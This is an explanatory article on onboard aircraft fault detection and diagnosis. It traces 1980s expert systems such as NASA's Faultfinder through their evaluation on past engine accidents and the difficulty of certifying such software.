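# Machine learning for onboard aircraft fault monitoring and diagnosis, from 1980s expert systems to modern methods

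## How an aircraft notices and explains its own faults

Onboard fault monitoring uses sensors and software to detect faults in an aircraft during flight. An airliner's computers collect readings such as pressures, temperatures and shaft speeds from the engines, hydraulics and electrical supply. They compare these readings with limits that engineers chose when designing the aircraft, show the pilots a message when a reading crosses a limit, and store information for mechanics to read after landing. Since the early 1980s, researchers have tried to make this software better at working out what has broken, first with hand-written rules and engineering models and later with methods that learn from data.

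In *Robust Fault Diagnosis of Physical Systems in Operation* (1991), the NASA researcher Kathy Abbott defined a fault as something that has broken or gone wrong in a component, such as a leak in a fuel line. She defined a symptom as a difference between how a system behaves and how it would behave if healthy, such as a fuel flow reading that is too high. Detection means deciding that a fault is present. Diagnosis means deciding which component is at fault and, where possible, how it failed and what else it has affected. Prognosis means estimating when a component will fail, usually as a remaining useful life in hours or flights.

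### One engine fault, from sensor to workshop

On 16 August 2016 an AirAsia X Airbus A330 was cruising at 38,000 feet towards Alice Springs when a shaft broke in the right engine. The shaft drove the pump that feeds oil to the engine's bearings. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *Engine failure involving Airbus A330, 9M-XXD* (2019), measured oil pressure fell from 90 psi to zero within seven seconds. Thirteen seconds after the break, the aircraft's alerting computer lit the master warning lights, sounded an alert and displayed a red message, ENG 2 OIL LO PR, with a procedure beneath it.

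The message correctly reported low oil pressure, a symptom with several possible causes. SKYbrary's *Airplane Turbofan Engine Operation and Malfunctions*, a training text for pilots, explains that it can result from a failed pump, a leak that runs the system dry, a failed bearing or gearbox, or a faulty indicator. The pilots reduced the engine to idle, as the procedure required. The next step was to shut the engine down if the warning persisted. It persisted, but the other readings looked normal to them and the tank still showed oil, so they began to suspect the indicator.

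The oil was probably in the tank because of the fault. With the pump stopped, air pressure in the bearing chambers would have pushed the remaining oil back to the tank, and the indicated quantity rose by about a third. About three and a half minutes after reducing the engine to idle, the pilots added thrust to check it. Airflow through the compressor broke down about 40 seconds later and again 42 seconds after that, and the engine failed. The pilots shut it down and diverted to Melbourne.

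On the ground, a mechanic instead had to find the broken pump shaft and the parts that its failure had ruined. AeroInside's *AirAsia X A333 near Alice Springs on Aug 16th 2016* reports damage to ball and roller bearings consistent with running the engine without oil pressure.

### What the crew needs and what the mechanic needs

The A330 pilots needed to know that the engine really had no oil pressure and that they should shut it down. Knowing which shaft had broken would have helped only by convincing them that the warning was real.

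Abbott described how a diagnosis for the crew differs from one for mechanics. The crew have to keep the aircraft flying, so a diagnosis for them should give what caused the fault, how it affects other systems, and the path along which it is spreading. Her example is an electrical generator driven by an engine. If the engine fails, the generator stops, though nothing is wrong with it. The pilots must know that they have lost its power, but the mechanic, who needs to know which part to repair or replace, can leave the generator alone.

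The crew can often act safely on a coarse diagnosis. Experts whom Abbott interviewed described a cautious default. A pilot who knew only that an engine's fan had failed would shut the engine down, while a pilot who knew that the cause was ice would switch on the de-icing system. More detail is useful when it changes what the pilot does. The FAA's *Turbofan Engine Malfunction Recognition and Response* (2009), from a joint industry and regulator project, took a similar view of pilot training. It grouped malfunctions by the symptoms that pilots meet, on the grounds that similar symptoms tend to prompt similar responses. The crew must still answer some coarse questions correctly, above all which engine has the problem. The project's accident and incident records include many crews who shut down or throttled back the healthy engine.

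The FAA's certification rule for alerts on large aircraft, *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), requires an alert to give pilots the information they need to identify the abnormal condition and determine the right action, if there is one. Warnings call for immediate awareness and an immediate response, cautions for immediate awareness and a later response, and advisories for awareness and, if needed, a response. The accompanying guidance, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), adds that a condition should not produce an alert if the crew does not need to be aware of it. The failure of one sensor among several may be such a condition. It still matters to a mechanic, so designers have the system report it separately. In the Boeing-style alerting system that KLM UK Training describes, a separate panel selects the maintenance data.

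Mechanics may also have to make a prognosis. In another A330 case, the ATSB reported that a crew flying into Los Angeles had seen an advisory for high engine vibration. Two engineers investigated between flights and noticed particles in the exhaust. After the next flight, an inspection found one compressor blade missing and another broken about halfway up. The aircraft had detected the vibration, but the engineers still had to find its source and judge whether the engine could safely make another flight.

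### Built-in tests and fixed limits

A built-in test is a check that a piece of equipment runs on itself. Some tests run when the equipment powers up, some repeat in the background, and some run only when a person starts them. Many engine fire detectors, for example, use loops of heat-sensitive cable around the engine. On some aircraft, the pilots can test the loops after a warning, which may reveal a faulty detector and keep them from shutting down a good engine. The test checks only the detector, though, so a working detector set off by a leak of hot air will pass. According to the FAA project, most fire warnings come from such leaks.

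A limit check compares a reading with a fixed number, such as a minimum oil pressure or a maximum exhaust temperature. If several sensors measure the same quantity, software can also compare their readings and discard the one that differs from the rest. These methods are simple, predictable and fit existing certification practice. However, the limit is hard to choose, because a tight one triggers alarms from ordinary fluctuation and a loose one lets a fault grow undetected.

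A reading can also be abnormal without crossing any limit. An exhaust temperature that is normal at take-off may be far too high for a gentle descent. *Engine monitoring display study*, a NASA simulator experiment, tested one set of messages on pilots' screens for readings beyond their caution or warning limits, and another for readings that deviated from the values expected in current conditions.

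A residual is the difference between a measured value and the value a model predicts. The monitor Abbott described feeds the altitude, air temperature and throttle setting into a simulation of a healthy engine, then compares the simulated readings with the real ones. Even a healthy engine produces residuals, because sensors are noisy and simulations are imperfect, so the designer has to decide how large a residual must be to count as a symptom.

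### Why diagnosis is harder in flight

A crew, or a program that helps one, has to diagnose a fault while the damage is still spreading, whereas a mechanic usually starts work after it has stopped. The AAIB (2025), Britain's air accident investigator, described a July 2024 failure on an ATR 42 turboprop. A main bearing in the left engine degraded until the turbines lost their position and struck the parts around them. Torque fell from 90% to zero within a second as the turbine temperature rose. A message that the engine had exceeded a limit appeared about a second later, and a fire warning interrupted the pilots' checklist at 11 seconds. A fuel line had worked loose, possibly from the jolt of the failure, and the leaking fuel had ignited. A diagnosis made after two seconds would have lacked the fire warning that was available after twelve. Abbott pointed out that the order in which symptoms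 appear can help show where the fault began.

One fault can also resemble several. When the flame in an engine goes out at low power, pilots may first notice generators dropping off line, and according to the SKYbrary text, crews have mistaken this for an electrical problem. If several engines stop, electrical, pneumatic and hydraulic symptoms can appear together, and some crews have worked through those systems without recognising that they had no engine power. Alerting software can reduce the confusion by combining the resulting alerts into a single higher-level one, which the FAA guidance allows. The same kind of fault can also look different each time. For example, a broken turbine blade follows an unpredictable path and may or may not strike other blades.

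A mechanic on the ground can open the engine, attach instruments or swap a part, but a crew in the air can run only tests that do not endanger the flight. The A330 pilots ran such a test when they added thrust, and the ATSB found that this led to the first stall and ultimately to the engine's failure.

Sensors also miss some faults. A fuel temperature sensor can give a normal reading even if the fuel line around it is damaged. On the ATR 42, specialists found the failed bearing only when they took the engine apart, and the crew learned of the fuel leak only after parking. The crew still handled the emergency well because the same checklist covers an engine fire and severe mechanical damage.

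Fault diagnosis is also difficult because the operator compensates for the fault, as Schutte, Abbott and colleagues (1987) noted in *An evaluation of a real-time fault diagnosis expert system for aircraft applications*. An autopilot can do the same. If one engine slowly loses thrust, the autopilot adjusts the controls to hold the aircraft on course, which partly hides the symptom a pilot would otherwise feel.

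### Three families of method

The oldest approach to automatic diagnosis uses rules. An expert system is a program that reasons from explicit knowledge, usually if-then rules, obtained from human experts. One of Abbott's rules recognises a separated turbine blade from a sequence of changes in engine readings. Exhaust temperature and engine pressure ratio fluctuate, and the two shaft speeds fluctuate at the same time or soon after. Then the temperature rises and the pressure ratio falls, and finally both shaft speeds drop. A rule like this gives a specific answer quickly, and an engineer can read it and dispute it. It can't diagnose a fault that nobody wrote a rule for, and nobody can guarantee that a list of possible failures is complete.

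Model-based diagnosis starts from an engineer's explicit description of how the system works. Some models are numerical. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes a method for aircraft engines that uses a bank of Kalman filters, algorithms that estimate a system's state by combining a model's predictions with noisy measurements. Each filter assumes a different failure, and in such a scheme the most likely diagnosis is the failure whose filter best predicts the readings. Other models record only which components depend on which. Abbott's program Draphys used one alongside its rules, so it could implicate a fan without information about how the fan had failed. Models therefore cover more faults than rules do, but their diagnoses are often vaguer, and someone has to build the models and keep them accurate.

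With a learned method, engineers fit the program's behaviour to data instead of writing it out. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as healthy or as showing a particular fault. Serious faults are rare, though, so it has few examples of them to learn from. An anomaly detector avoids this problem by training mainly on healthy data and flagging whatever looks different. It can flag a fault that no one foresaw, but it may also flag an unfamiliar route or an unusually hot day, and by itself it does not indicate which component to suspect. Engineers can also combine the families of methods. For example, a learned model can predict the normal reading while hand-written rules interpret the residual.

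### The arithmetic of rare faults

All of these methods have to cope with how rare faults are. Suppose that a certain fault occurs on one flight in 10,000, and that a detector catches 95% of such faults but has a false alarm rate, the share of healthy flights on which it reports a fault, of 1%. Over a million flights, the detector will catch 95 of the 100 faults and raise 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 healthy flights. Its precision, the share of alarms that correspond to a real fault, is 95 divided by 10,094, or just under 1%, so mechanics would investigate about 105 false alarms for each true one.

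In general, if p is the share of flights with a fault, d the share of faults caught and f the false alarm rate, then precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). When p is very small, f dominates the result. A detector that caught every fault but kept the 1% false alarm rate would still have a precision of only 1%. Reducing false alarms has far more effect:

| False alarm rate | False alarms per million flights | True alarms | Precision |
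|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 95 | 90% |

These rates are per flight and for one detector. An aircraft with 100 independent detectors, each at 0.01%, would have a false alarm on about 1% of its flights. A program that makes a decision every second makes 7,200 of them in a two-hour flight, so a rate of 0.01% per decision would produce an average of about 0.7 false alarms per flight. Requiring a symptom to last for several seconds removes many of these false alarms but delays the warning.

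Requiring two detectors to agree before raising an alarm also reduces false alarms. If each detector catches 95% of faults and has a 1% false alarm rate, and their errors are independent, the combined false alarm rate is 0.01% and the pair still catches about 90% of faults. The reduction is smaller if both detectors depend on the same sensor.

The SKYbrary text reports that oil system readings have historically given false indications about as often as genuine ones, a precision of about 50%. It advises pilots to check one oil reading against the others. The FAA guidance warns that frequent false alerts reduce a crew's confidence and may lead them to ignore a real one. The A330 pilots did not believe a genuine alarm. The precision an alert needs depends on who must act on it. A mechanic can investigate a doubtful message while the aircraft is parked, but a pilot who acts on one may shut down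 an engine on an aircraft that has only two.

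## Expert systems of the 1980s and their tests on past accidents

In late 1977 the US Department of Transportation gave the University of Illinois a grant to study whether an onboard computer could make airline flights safer. After the first year the researchers worked directly with the FAA. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Error Prevention* (Chien, Brew et al., 1980) describes the system they designed, SECURE. The researchers had interviewed pilots, including six senior United Airlines captains, and watched crews handle hydraulic, generator and engine failures in simulators. Crew members said that cockpit warnings were close to the limit of what people could respond to, and that crews sometimes doubted whether a signal was real. The pilots wanted a computer that would check the instruments, suggest recovery procedures and report problems at suitable moments.

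The group connected the diagnostic program to their own software model of a three-engine jet, in which they could introduce faults. In their main demonstration, the aircraft has just taken off and is flying more slowly and climbing less steeply than it should. The program infers that either thrust is too low or drag is too high, so it checks the engines, flaps, slats and landing gear. It finds that a bleed valve, which releases compressed air from an engine, has failed, and that a flap has stuck open. It then recommends shutting down that engine, limiting speed to protect the flap and climbing more slowly.

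The diagnosis has four steps. If an engine seems to be producing too little thrust, the program first lists the faults that could cause this. It then checks the systems that depend on the engine. If the flame has gone out, generator output, oil pressure and hydraulic pressure should fall too, and if they look normal, the program concludes that an instrument is wrong. If they confirm the problem, it works backwards through the systems that the engine depends on, such as the fuel supply and the electricity that powers the fuel pumps. If those are working, it compares the symptoms with a list of faults inside the engine.

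The second step can mislead if the effects of a fault take time to appear. A similar check by hand led the AirAsia X pilots to doubt a genuine warning. The Illinois demonstration could not show how often the program would make such mistakes, because the researchers had written both the simulated aircraft and the knowledge used to diagnose it, and had time for only a few scenarios.

Ali, Scharnhorst and colleagues (1986), at the University of Tennessee Space Institute, took a similar approach. In *A Flight Expert System (FLES) For On-Board Fault Monitoring And Diagnosis*, they described a prototype that ran on simulated sensor readings for an aircraft based partly on the Boeing 737 and partly on a Lockheed concept for a future airliner. Their main idea was to separate malfunctions, in which a component can no longer do its job, from maladjustments, in which a control is in the wrong position.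 In a later survey, *Intelligent systems in aerospace*, Ali (1990) explained that a program can recognise a maladjustment only if it has information about the current phase of flight. Extended flaps, for example, are normal on landing but wrong in cruise, whereas an electrical short is a fault at any time.

The Tennessee group also set out rules for diagnosing faults from sensor readings. A program should verify the readings against other information, because sensors are sometimes less reliable than the components they measure. It should check for dangerous faults first and leave very unlikely ones until last. It should also record which components it has diagnosed as failed, and why.

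### Faultfinder's monitor and rules

NASA's Langley Research Center tested its program, Faultfinder, on real accidents. Faultfinder covered a Boeing 737's two Pratt & Whitney JT8D-7 engines, their oil and fuel systems, and the aircraft's hydraulics. Its monitor detected symptoms and passed them to a second part, Draphys, for diagnosis.

When a reading differs too much from the value the engine simulation predicts, the monitor converts the residual into a short description of when the symptom began, whether the reading is higher or lower than expected, whether it is rising or falling, and whether it is steady or fluctuating. According to Abbott, Draphys needs to receive symptoms as soon as they arise. If the monitor waited for readings to cross fixed limits, the fault would usually have spread a long way before diagnosis began, and the readings might cross their limits in a different order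 than they became abnormal.

Draphys first compares the symptoms with rules for known faults. One rule is for a foreign object in the engine, usually a bird. It requires three readings to fluctuate at the same time: exhaust temperature, fuel flow and engine pressure ratio, which is the air pressure at the exhaust divided by that at the inlet. The temperature and the pressure ratio must then each start to fall as soon as they stop fluctuating. In Abbott's example, the temperature starts to fluctuate at time 5 and the other two at time 6. The temperature starts to fall at time 12 and the pressure ratio at time 14. She counted this as a match, so the rule must tolerate small differences in timing.

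Icing begins with the same fluctuations as a bird strike. Later symptoms can distinguish the two faults, but a rule applies only when all its conditions are met. Until then the program reports neither fault, even though a pilot might benefit from knowing it is probably one of the two. Abbott considered writing a separate rule for each stage of each fault, but this would have required many more rules.

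Abbott also had difficulty finding out what the rules should contain. Pilots could not describe the small, brief deviations that the monitor detected, because their dials were too coarse to show them. She found that pilots rarely diagnosed faults and instead responded to certain symptoms with certain actions. Engine designers and past cases helped, but nobody had seen every form that a fault can take. An engine that ingests one small bird, for example, may show quite different symptoms from one that ingests a flock of gulls.

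### Identifying a component without knowing how it failed

When no rule applies, Draphys tries to identify the faulty component without working out how it failed. It treats a hydraulic line or a fuel flow reading only as abnormal, without distinguishing a clogged line from a leaking one or a high reading from a low one.

To do this, Draphys uses a map of how the aircraft works. A link from one component to another means that the second depends on the first. Because the map describes a healthy aircraft, nobody has to predict how a broken turbine blade will bounce around inside the engine. The complete model, including a second map described below, had about 40 components and 100 links. Some of the components were sensors, which can also fail.

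Abbott illustrated the method with a failed fan. In the engine she modelled, the fan compresses incoming air and passes it to a high-pressure compressor. The air then enters the combustor, where burning fuel heats it, and leaves through the turbines. The turbines drive the fan and the compressor through two shafts, so the effects of a fault can travel through the engine and back to where they began. N1 is the fan's rotation speed, and N2 is the high-pressure compressor's.

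Suppose the monitor first reports an abnormal N1. This is an engine reading, so Draphys searches only the engine. It assumes each engine component in turn is faulty and follows the links to find which readings should then be abnormal.

- If the compressor were faulty, N2 should be abnormal almost at once. N2 is still normal, so Draphys rejects this explanation.
- If the fan were faulty, N1 should be abnormal, as it is. The compressor depends on the fan, but since N2 is normal, Draphys assumes that the effect has not yet travelled that far. This explanation survives.
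- If the N1 sensor were faulty, N1 would be wrong and nothing else would change. This explanation survives too.

Shortly afterwards, N2 also becomes abnormal, and Draphys tries to extend its two remaining explanations to cover the new symptom. A faulty fan can explain it, because the fan supplies air to the compressor. The compressor does not depend on the N1 sensor, so Draphys rules out a faulty sensor and keeps the faulty fan as its explanation.

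The program also lists what the fault has affected. It marks the compressor as definitely affected because N2 confirms it. It can mark a component without its own sensor as possibly affected. If exhaust temperature and pressure ratio later become abnormal, the fault must have passed through the combustor to reach the turbines, so Draphys marks the combustor as definitely affected.

This example works because the symptoms appear one at a time. If N1, N2, exhaust temperature and pressure ratio all became abnormal together, a fault in any of the engine's main parts could explain them. The method also assumes a single fault. The N1 sensor and the compressor could fail independently and produce the same two symptoms, but Draphys does not consider combinations when one fault can explain the symptoms, and Abbott had not yet programmed it to diagnose independent faults.

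Abbott also simplified the problem by assuming that faults do not come and go, that nothing hides their symptoms, and that the crew does nothing to correct the problem during the diagnosis. In practice, crews often act. In one of the accidents she later used as a test, the pilot of a Lockheed L-1011 saw an abnormal N2 reading and reduced the throttle. The reading returned to normal, but the engine later broke up.

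### Following damage from a broken blade

A fan blade can break off, leave the engine and cut a hydraulic line in the wing. The monitor then reports abnormal N1 and abnormal hydraulic pressure. The functional map does not connect these symptoms, because the hydraulic line does not depend on the fan. A program using only that map would have to conclude that two unrelated things had failed at once.

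Abbott therefore gave Draphys a second map, which shows where a broken component could damage another one nearby. The links on this map have a direction, since a fan blade can cut the hydraulic line but a broken hydraulic line will not damage the fan. Draphys can use the map to trace a path from the fan to the line.

Neither map is enough once the damage spreads further. The broken fan disturbs the compressor, and the cut line affects the control surfaces it supplies. Draphys joins three partial explanations, which cover the physical damage from the fan to the line, the effects inside the engine, and the effects in the hydraulic system. The crew would receive one explanation that also lists the flight controls they might lose.

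The program tries the simplest kinds of explanation first. It begins with the rules, then looks for a fault that spreads through functional links, then one that spreads through physical damage, and finally one that spreads through both.

Engineers still have to decide which physical links to include. In 1973 the fan of a DC-10's right-hand engine broke up, and fragments struck the engine on the opposite wing. Abbott wrote that a full version of Draphys probably would not contain such an unlikely link, so it would treat any symptoms in the struck engine as a separate fault. Including every conceivable link would slow the search and produce too many explanations to choose between.

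### The test on eight engine accidents

Abbott collected eight reports by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on airliner accidents and incidents that involved a single engine fault. She used four of them while designing Draphys and did not examine the other four until the program was finished. Paul Schutte, a colleague who knew the monitor but not the design of Draphys, then read all eight reports and wrote out the symptoms that the monitor would have produced. Schutte and colleagues published a first evaluation in 1987.

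Abbott's 1988 paper, *Robust Operative Diagnosis as Problem Solving in a Hypothesis Space*, counted a diagnosis as successful if the correct explanation was among those the program produced. The researchers ran both the rules and the component-level reasoning on every case, although Draphys would normally use component-level reasoning only when the rules failed. The table gives the results from Abbott's thesis, and italics mark the answers that the 1988 paper scored as correct.

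| Accident | What failed | Answer from the rules | Answer from component-level reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737, Philadelphia, 1970 | Turbine blade | *Turbine blade separation* or flameout | Fan, compressor, combustor or *turbine* |
| DC-10, near Albuquerque, 1973 | Fan | Turbine blade separation | *Fan* |
| DC-10, near Washington Dulles, 1981 | Fan blade | Turbine blade separation | *Fan* |
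| DC-10, New York, 1975 | Engine ingested gulls | None | *Fan*, compressor, combustor or turbine |
| DC-9, New Hope, Georgia, 1977 | Both engines ingested water | Flameout or turbine blade separation | Combustor, turbine or pressure ratio sensor |
| DC-10, Chicago, 1979 | Engine separated from wing | Fuel system failure or flameout | *Fan* |
| DC-10, Miami, 1981 | Turbine disk | *Turbine blade separation* | *Turbine*, combustor or pressure ratio sensor |
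| L-1011, near New York, 1981 | Bearing | Flameout or turbine blade separation | *Compressor* |

The component-level reasoning succeeded in seven of the eight cases, and the rules succeeded in two. Five of those seven cases involved physical damage, which suggests that the second map was useful.

The accident Draphys failed to diagnose was that of a DC-9 that flew through heavy thunderstorms. The NTSB found that water entering both engines, together with movement of the thrust levers, caused severe stalling and damage in the compressors. Draphys looked only for faulty components, and nothing in the engine had broken at the start, so it could not identify the air and water entering the engine as the cause. Abbott thought a rule for this situation would have been valuable because it could have warned the crew not to move the levers.

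The seven successful diagnoses varied in how much a crew could have learned from them. In four, Draphys named a single component. In the Philadelphia and New York DC-10 cases, it named all four main parts of the engine, which is little more than saying that the engine had failed. The reconstructed symptoms in those two cases all began at the same moment, so Draphys could not use their order to narrow the list.

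The scoring was also lenient in judging the faulty component. In Chicago the engine and its supporting pylon tore off the wing, and Draphys named the fan. The fan was the only engine component that the physical map linked to the hydraulic line, so no other answer could connect the engine symptoms with the hydraulic ones. The paper counted the fan as correct because, Abbott argued, the crew most needed to know about the loss of thrust and the hydraulic damage, and Draphys had identified both. In the L-1011 case, a compressor blade had cut the hydraulic line, but the map had no link between the two, so Draphys correctly named the compressor but wrongly traced the damage through the fan.

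### What the rules would have done in service

The rules diagnosed a separated turbine blade in six of the eight cases, and four of those diagnoses were wrong. The rule for this fault required only a few symptoms, and it applied even when the aircraft had other symptoms that a separated blade would not explain. The component-level reasoning accepts an explanation only if it accounts for all the symptoms. Abbott suggested applying the same requirement to the rules and adding a rule for fan failures.

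This weakness affects the main result. Bonnice and Baker (1988), of the Draper Laboratory, reviewed Faultfinder for NASA in *Intelligent Fault Diagnosis and Failure Management of Flight Control Actuation Systems*. They pointed out that if the rules nearly always produce an answer, Draphys will seldom use its better method, component-level reasoning. In the thesis results, the rules gave no answer only in the gull case. Run in its normal order, Draphys would therefore have diagnosed three of the eight cases correctly by the 1988 paper's scoring. The rules would have diagnosed the two turbine failures, and component-level reasoning would have diagnosed the gull case.

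Bonnice and Baker wrote that the rules had produced a diagnosis for every case in the evaluation they reviewed, but Abbott's thesis records none for the gull case. If Bonnice and Baker were right, the total would be two. Abbott judged some of the rules' other answers more leniently, accepting flameout as an accurate description of what eventually happened in several accidents, even though it was not the original fault.

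The order of the two methods was a design choice, based on how people deal with familiar faults before unfamiliar ones. An engineer could change the order or make the rules stricter, so neither total means that the component-level method was poor. But the test showed that a fast rule for common faults can do harm if it also matches uncommon ones.

### How much the test can prove

Schutte had no recordings of the engine readings, so he worked from the NTSB's accounts. These relied mostly on what the crews had noticed, and crews usually notice a problem only after several readings have changed. A real monitor might have detected the symptoms one by one, which would have made the task easier by letting Draphys eliminate more explanations.

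In other respects it made the task easier, because the written symptoms contained no sensor noise or errors from an engine simulation. Schutte also treated every engine as a JT8D-7, although many of the failures occurred in other models with different sensors. Abbott considered this acceptable because Draphys uses only general descriptions such as "abnormal", and the engines were similar at that level. She acknowledged that a test of the monitor would need numerical data from the correct type of engine.

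The definition of success also favoured the program. Abbott designed Draphys to err towards including healthy components in its explanations rather than risk leaving out the faulty one. It never produced more than six explanations, but it could not rank them by likelihood, so a crew would still have had to choose among them.

Eight cases are also very few. An exact 95% confidence interval for seven successes out of eight runs from about 47% to 99.7%. A program that succeeded only 47% of the time would still get at least seven of eight cases right in about one test in 40. Even this range is too favorable, because the calculation assumes all eight cases were new to the program, when half of them had shaped its design. On the four reserved cases alone, Draphys succeeded on either three or four, depending on whether the DC-9 case was among them. The interval would then start at about 19% or 40%.

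All eight cases involved a serious fault, so the test could not measure false alarms, which matter most when faults are rare. Estimating Faultfinder's false alarm rate would have required running the whole system, including the monitor, on many hours of data from healthy engines.

Speed was less of a concern, although it might have mattered in a failure as fast as the one on the ATR 42. Draphys produced every diagnosis in under ten seconds on a Symbolics workstation, a computer designed for artificial intelligence research, even though Abbott had not optimised the code.

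Abbott also considered whether a correct diagnosis could have changed the outcome. In Philadelphia, one engine failed during take-off. The other kept working, but the captain believed that both were failing, put the aircraft back down and ran off the end of the runway. Knowing which engine had failed could have prevented the accident, even without the further detail that a turbine blade had broken, which would have made no difference in the air. Draphys's least specific diagnosis would therefore have been enough, provided that the crew saw it in time and believed it.

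In Chicago, the separating engine also disabled the stall warning and the warning for mismatched wing slats. The NTSB judged that the crew could have survived if they had known about those losses. Draphys did not model either system. Abbott thought a larger version could probably have flagged both as possibly inoperative, but she did not build one.

### A later version for the National Aero-Space Plane

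Faultfinder was also used in a study for the National Aero-Space Plane, a proposed US aircraft that would take off from a runway and fly into orbit with a crew of two. In *A System Status Monitor for the National Aero-Space Plane*, Baumann and Bisbee explained that such an aircraft would need automatic diagnosis because its systems would do several jobs at once. The fuel, for example, might also cool the hot structure, so a fuel fault could quickly become a heating problem. The crew might also have to manage without the large ground teams that supported earlier spacecraft.

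Researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology extended the knowledge base to five systems, including thermal protection. They kept the two-stage diagnosis and added a function that suggests remedies. If the aircraft is climbing too slowly, for instance, the program identifies more thrust as a way to increase the climb rate, then searches for a way to increase thrust. When several actions would work, it selects the one that counteracts the most symptoms.

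The prototype had no working monitor, so a user chose symptoms from a list of 54 for the program to diagnose. Baumann and Bisbee reported that it succeeded when the symptoms were logically related but gave a default answer when they were not. They gave no success rate. Because the aircraft was still being planned, they had to guess at its design. They had not yet built the functions to check a remedy for harmful side effects, which a crew would need before acting on the program's advice.

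### Faults in the flight controls

Other researchers applied expert systems to flight controls, where a program has much less time to diagnose a fault. Bonnice and Baker studied actuators, the devices that move control surfaces such as the elevator. Military actuators had a false alarm problem. In one maintenance study they cited, 28% of the repair hours on the F-18's tail actuators went to units that had failed for unknown reasons.

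Bonnice and Baker reviewed five diagnostic programs that used artificial intelligence and concluded that the methods had little potential for actuators. A diagnostic system has to detect, locate and respond to a significant actuator failure within about 0.1 seconds, while the actuator is moving rapidly. Descriptions such as "high" and "low" are too imprecise to separate a failure from normal movement at that speed, and a search through possible explanations takes an unpredictable amount of time. An actuator also has few components and many sensors, so engineers can write out in advance how to find the failed part. Bonnice and Baker recommended keeping the established numerical methods and adding rules of thumb for special cases, such as conditions that the numerical model represents badly.

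One of the five programs, the Rule-Based Flight Control System, already combined the two approaches for a helicopter. A Kalman filter detected that something was wrong, and rules produced a list of suspect sensors and control surfaces. The program then ran a numerical model of each suspected failure over a recording of the most recent moments of flight, chose the model that best matched the recording, and adjusted the controls to compensate. The version reviewed considered only constant sensor errors and stuck components. Bonnice and Baker thought many of its parts were too simple for realistic use.

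Agarwal (1988), in *Automation Tools for Demonstration of Goal Directed and Self-Repairing Flight Control Systems*, also proposed keeping a conventional controller and adding an expert system to it. According to the study, which was for NASA's Dryden facility, such a program would need to produce the best answer available within a fixed time in flight, improve on it later, and be able to interrupt one task for a more urgent one. Agarwal demonstrated the idea only on a small simulated example with faulty sensors. Dryden researchers were also developing a flight status monitor, which Duke and Regenie (1985) had described in *Description of an Experimental Expert System Flight Status Monitor*.

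By 1990 Ali had concluded that most diagnostic programs of this kind could not work in real time. Many used so many rules that they responded slowly, and engineers found it hard to add or remove rules because they affected one another. Gupta and Ali had already tried another approach in 1988. Their program took examples of healthy and faulty jet engine data, covering faults such as an interrupted fuel supply or a lost bearing, and learned which patterns distinguished them.

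## Why expert systems were hard to validate

Before an airline could use a program like Faultfinder in flight, the program's developer would have to convince a regulator that it was safe. The evidence for this is called assurance, and in aviation the amount required depends on how much harm a failure could do. A failure is catastrophic if it could destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people aboard. It is hazardous if it could kill or seriously injure a few of them or leave the crew barely able to cope, and major if it significantly reduces safety margins or increases the crew's workload. The two lowest categories are minor failures and failures with no effect on safety. Catastrophic failures must happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, hazardous ones once in ten million, and major ones once in 100,000.

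Engineers can estimate hardware failure rates from records of how often parts break. Software does not wear out. A mistake in a program is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the program receives inputs that expose it. DO-178, the industry standard for airborne software, therefore calls for more thorough development and checking where a failure would be more severe, instead of setting a failure rate. RTCA, a US standards body, published the first version in 1982, followed by DO-178A in 1985, DO-178B in 1992 and DO-178C in 2011. Since DO-178B, the standard has had five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software that cannot affect safety.

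Under DO-178, developers write requirements for the software, break these into more detailed requirements, and write code to meet them. They must be able to trace every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. They then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the tests miss some code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

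Validation depends on a statement of what the software should do. According to a report by Rockwell Collins and SIFT, two aerospace contractors, civil certification assumes that developers can completely specify and verify correct behaviour before a system enters operation. Expert systems rarely came with such a specification.

### No agreed right answer

Abbott and a colleague at NASA Langley oversaw a study of whether quality checks for ordinary software would work for artificial intelligence. *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988) focused on aids for airline cockpits and used Faultfinder as an example of the kind of system that might fly first. Rushby found that such programs generally had no precise requirements. Developers built a prototype, tried it on some cases and added rules until it seemed to work. Mistakes could go unnoticed even in service, because almost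 any diagnosis may look reasonable until a mechanic takes the engine apart.

Developers could compare a program's answers with those of human experts, but experts make mistakes and disagree. In one evaluation of MYCIN, a medical program, a panel judged 65% of its recommendations correct, but no person in the comparison scored above 62.5%. Experts also disagreed about R1, which worked out how to assemble computer orders. Its developers accepted it after 50 test orders, many of them trivial, and a year later a human expert was still changing 40% to 50% of its configurations.

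Poor practice made the problem worse. *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, by French, Culbert and Hamilton, describes a survey of projects in NASA, other agencies and industry. Fewer than half had any documented requirements, and over 60% had particular trouble judging how much their tests covered. This was partly due to a lack of training, since many developers knew their subject well but had little programming experience. The team also worked with flight controllers on a program that monitored the Space Shuttle's electrical supply from the ground. One of the controllers' two test methods used about ten special cases, and they considered testing finished once the program passed them all.

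Ten cases are a tiny fraction of the situations such a program may have to diagnose. With 30 symptoms, each present or absent, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. A computer running 1,000 cases a second could finish them in 12 days, but an expert judging one answer a minute without a break would need about 2,000 years. Many of the combinations could never occur in a real aircraft, but the count also leaves out timing, which Draphys relied on. Just ten symptoms can appear in 3.6 million orders.

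When there are too many cases to test, testers usually assume that similar cases give similar results. This assumption is risky for expert systems because their rules interact. When several rules match the facts, the inference engine (the part of the program that applies the rules) has to choose which to use next. Rushby warned that a minor change in the input could alter this choice and produce a very different answer.

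### Limiting how badly a program can fail

In a workshop paper, *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1988), Rushby argued that for many systems the important question is "how badly can it fail?" His NASA report applied this idea to requirements, which it divided into service and competency requirements. Developers can specify and test service requirements, such as input formats, speed and explanations, as they would for any program. Rushby divided competency requirements, which concern the program's skill, into a desired level and a minimum level. The desired level, such as "as good as a factory expert", may have to stay vague, but the minimum level, which states what the program must never do, can often be exact.

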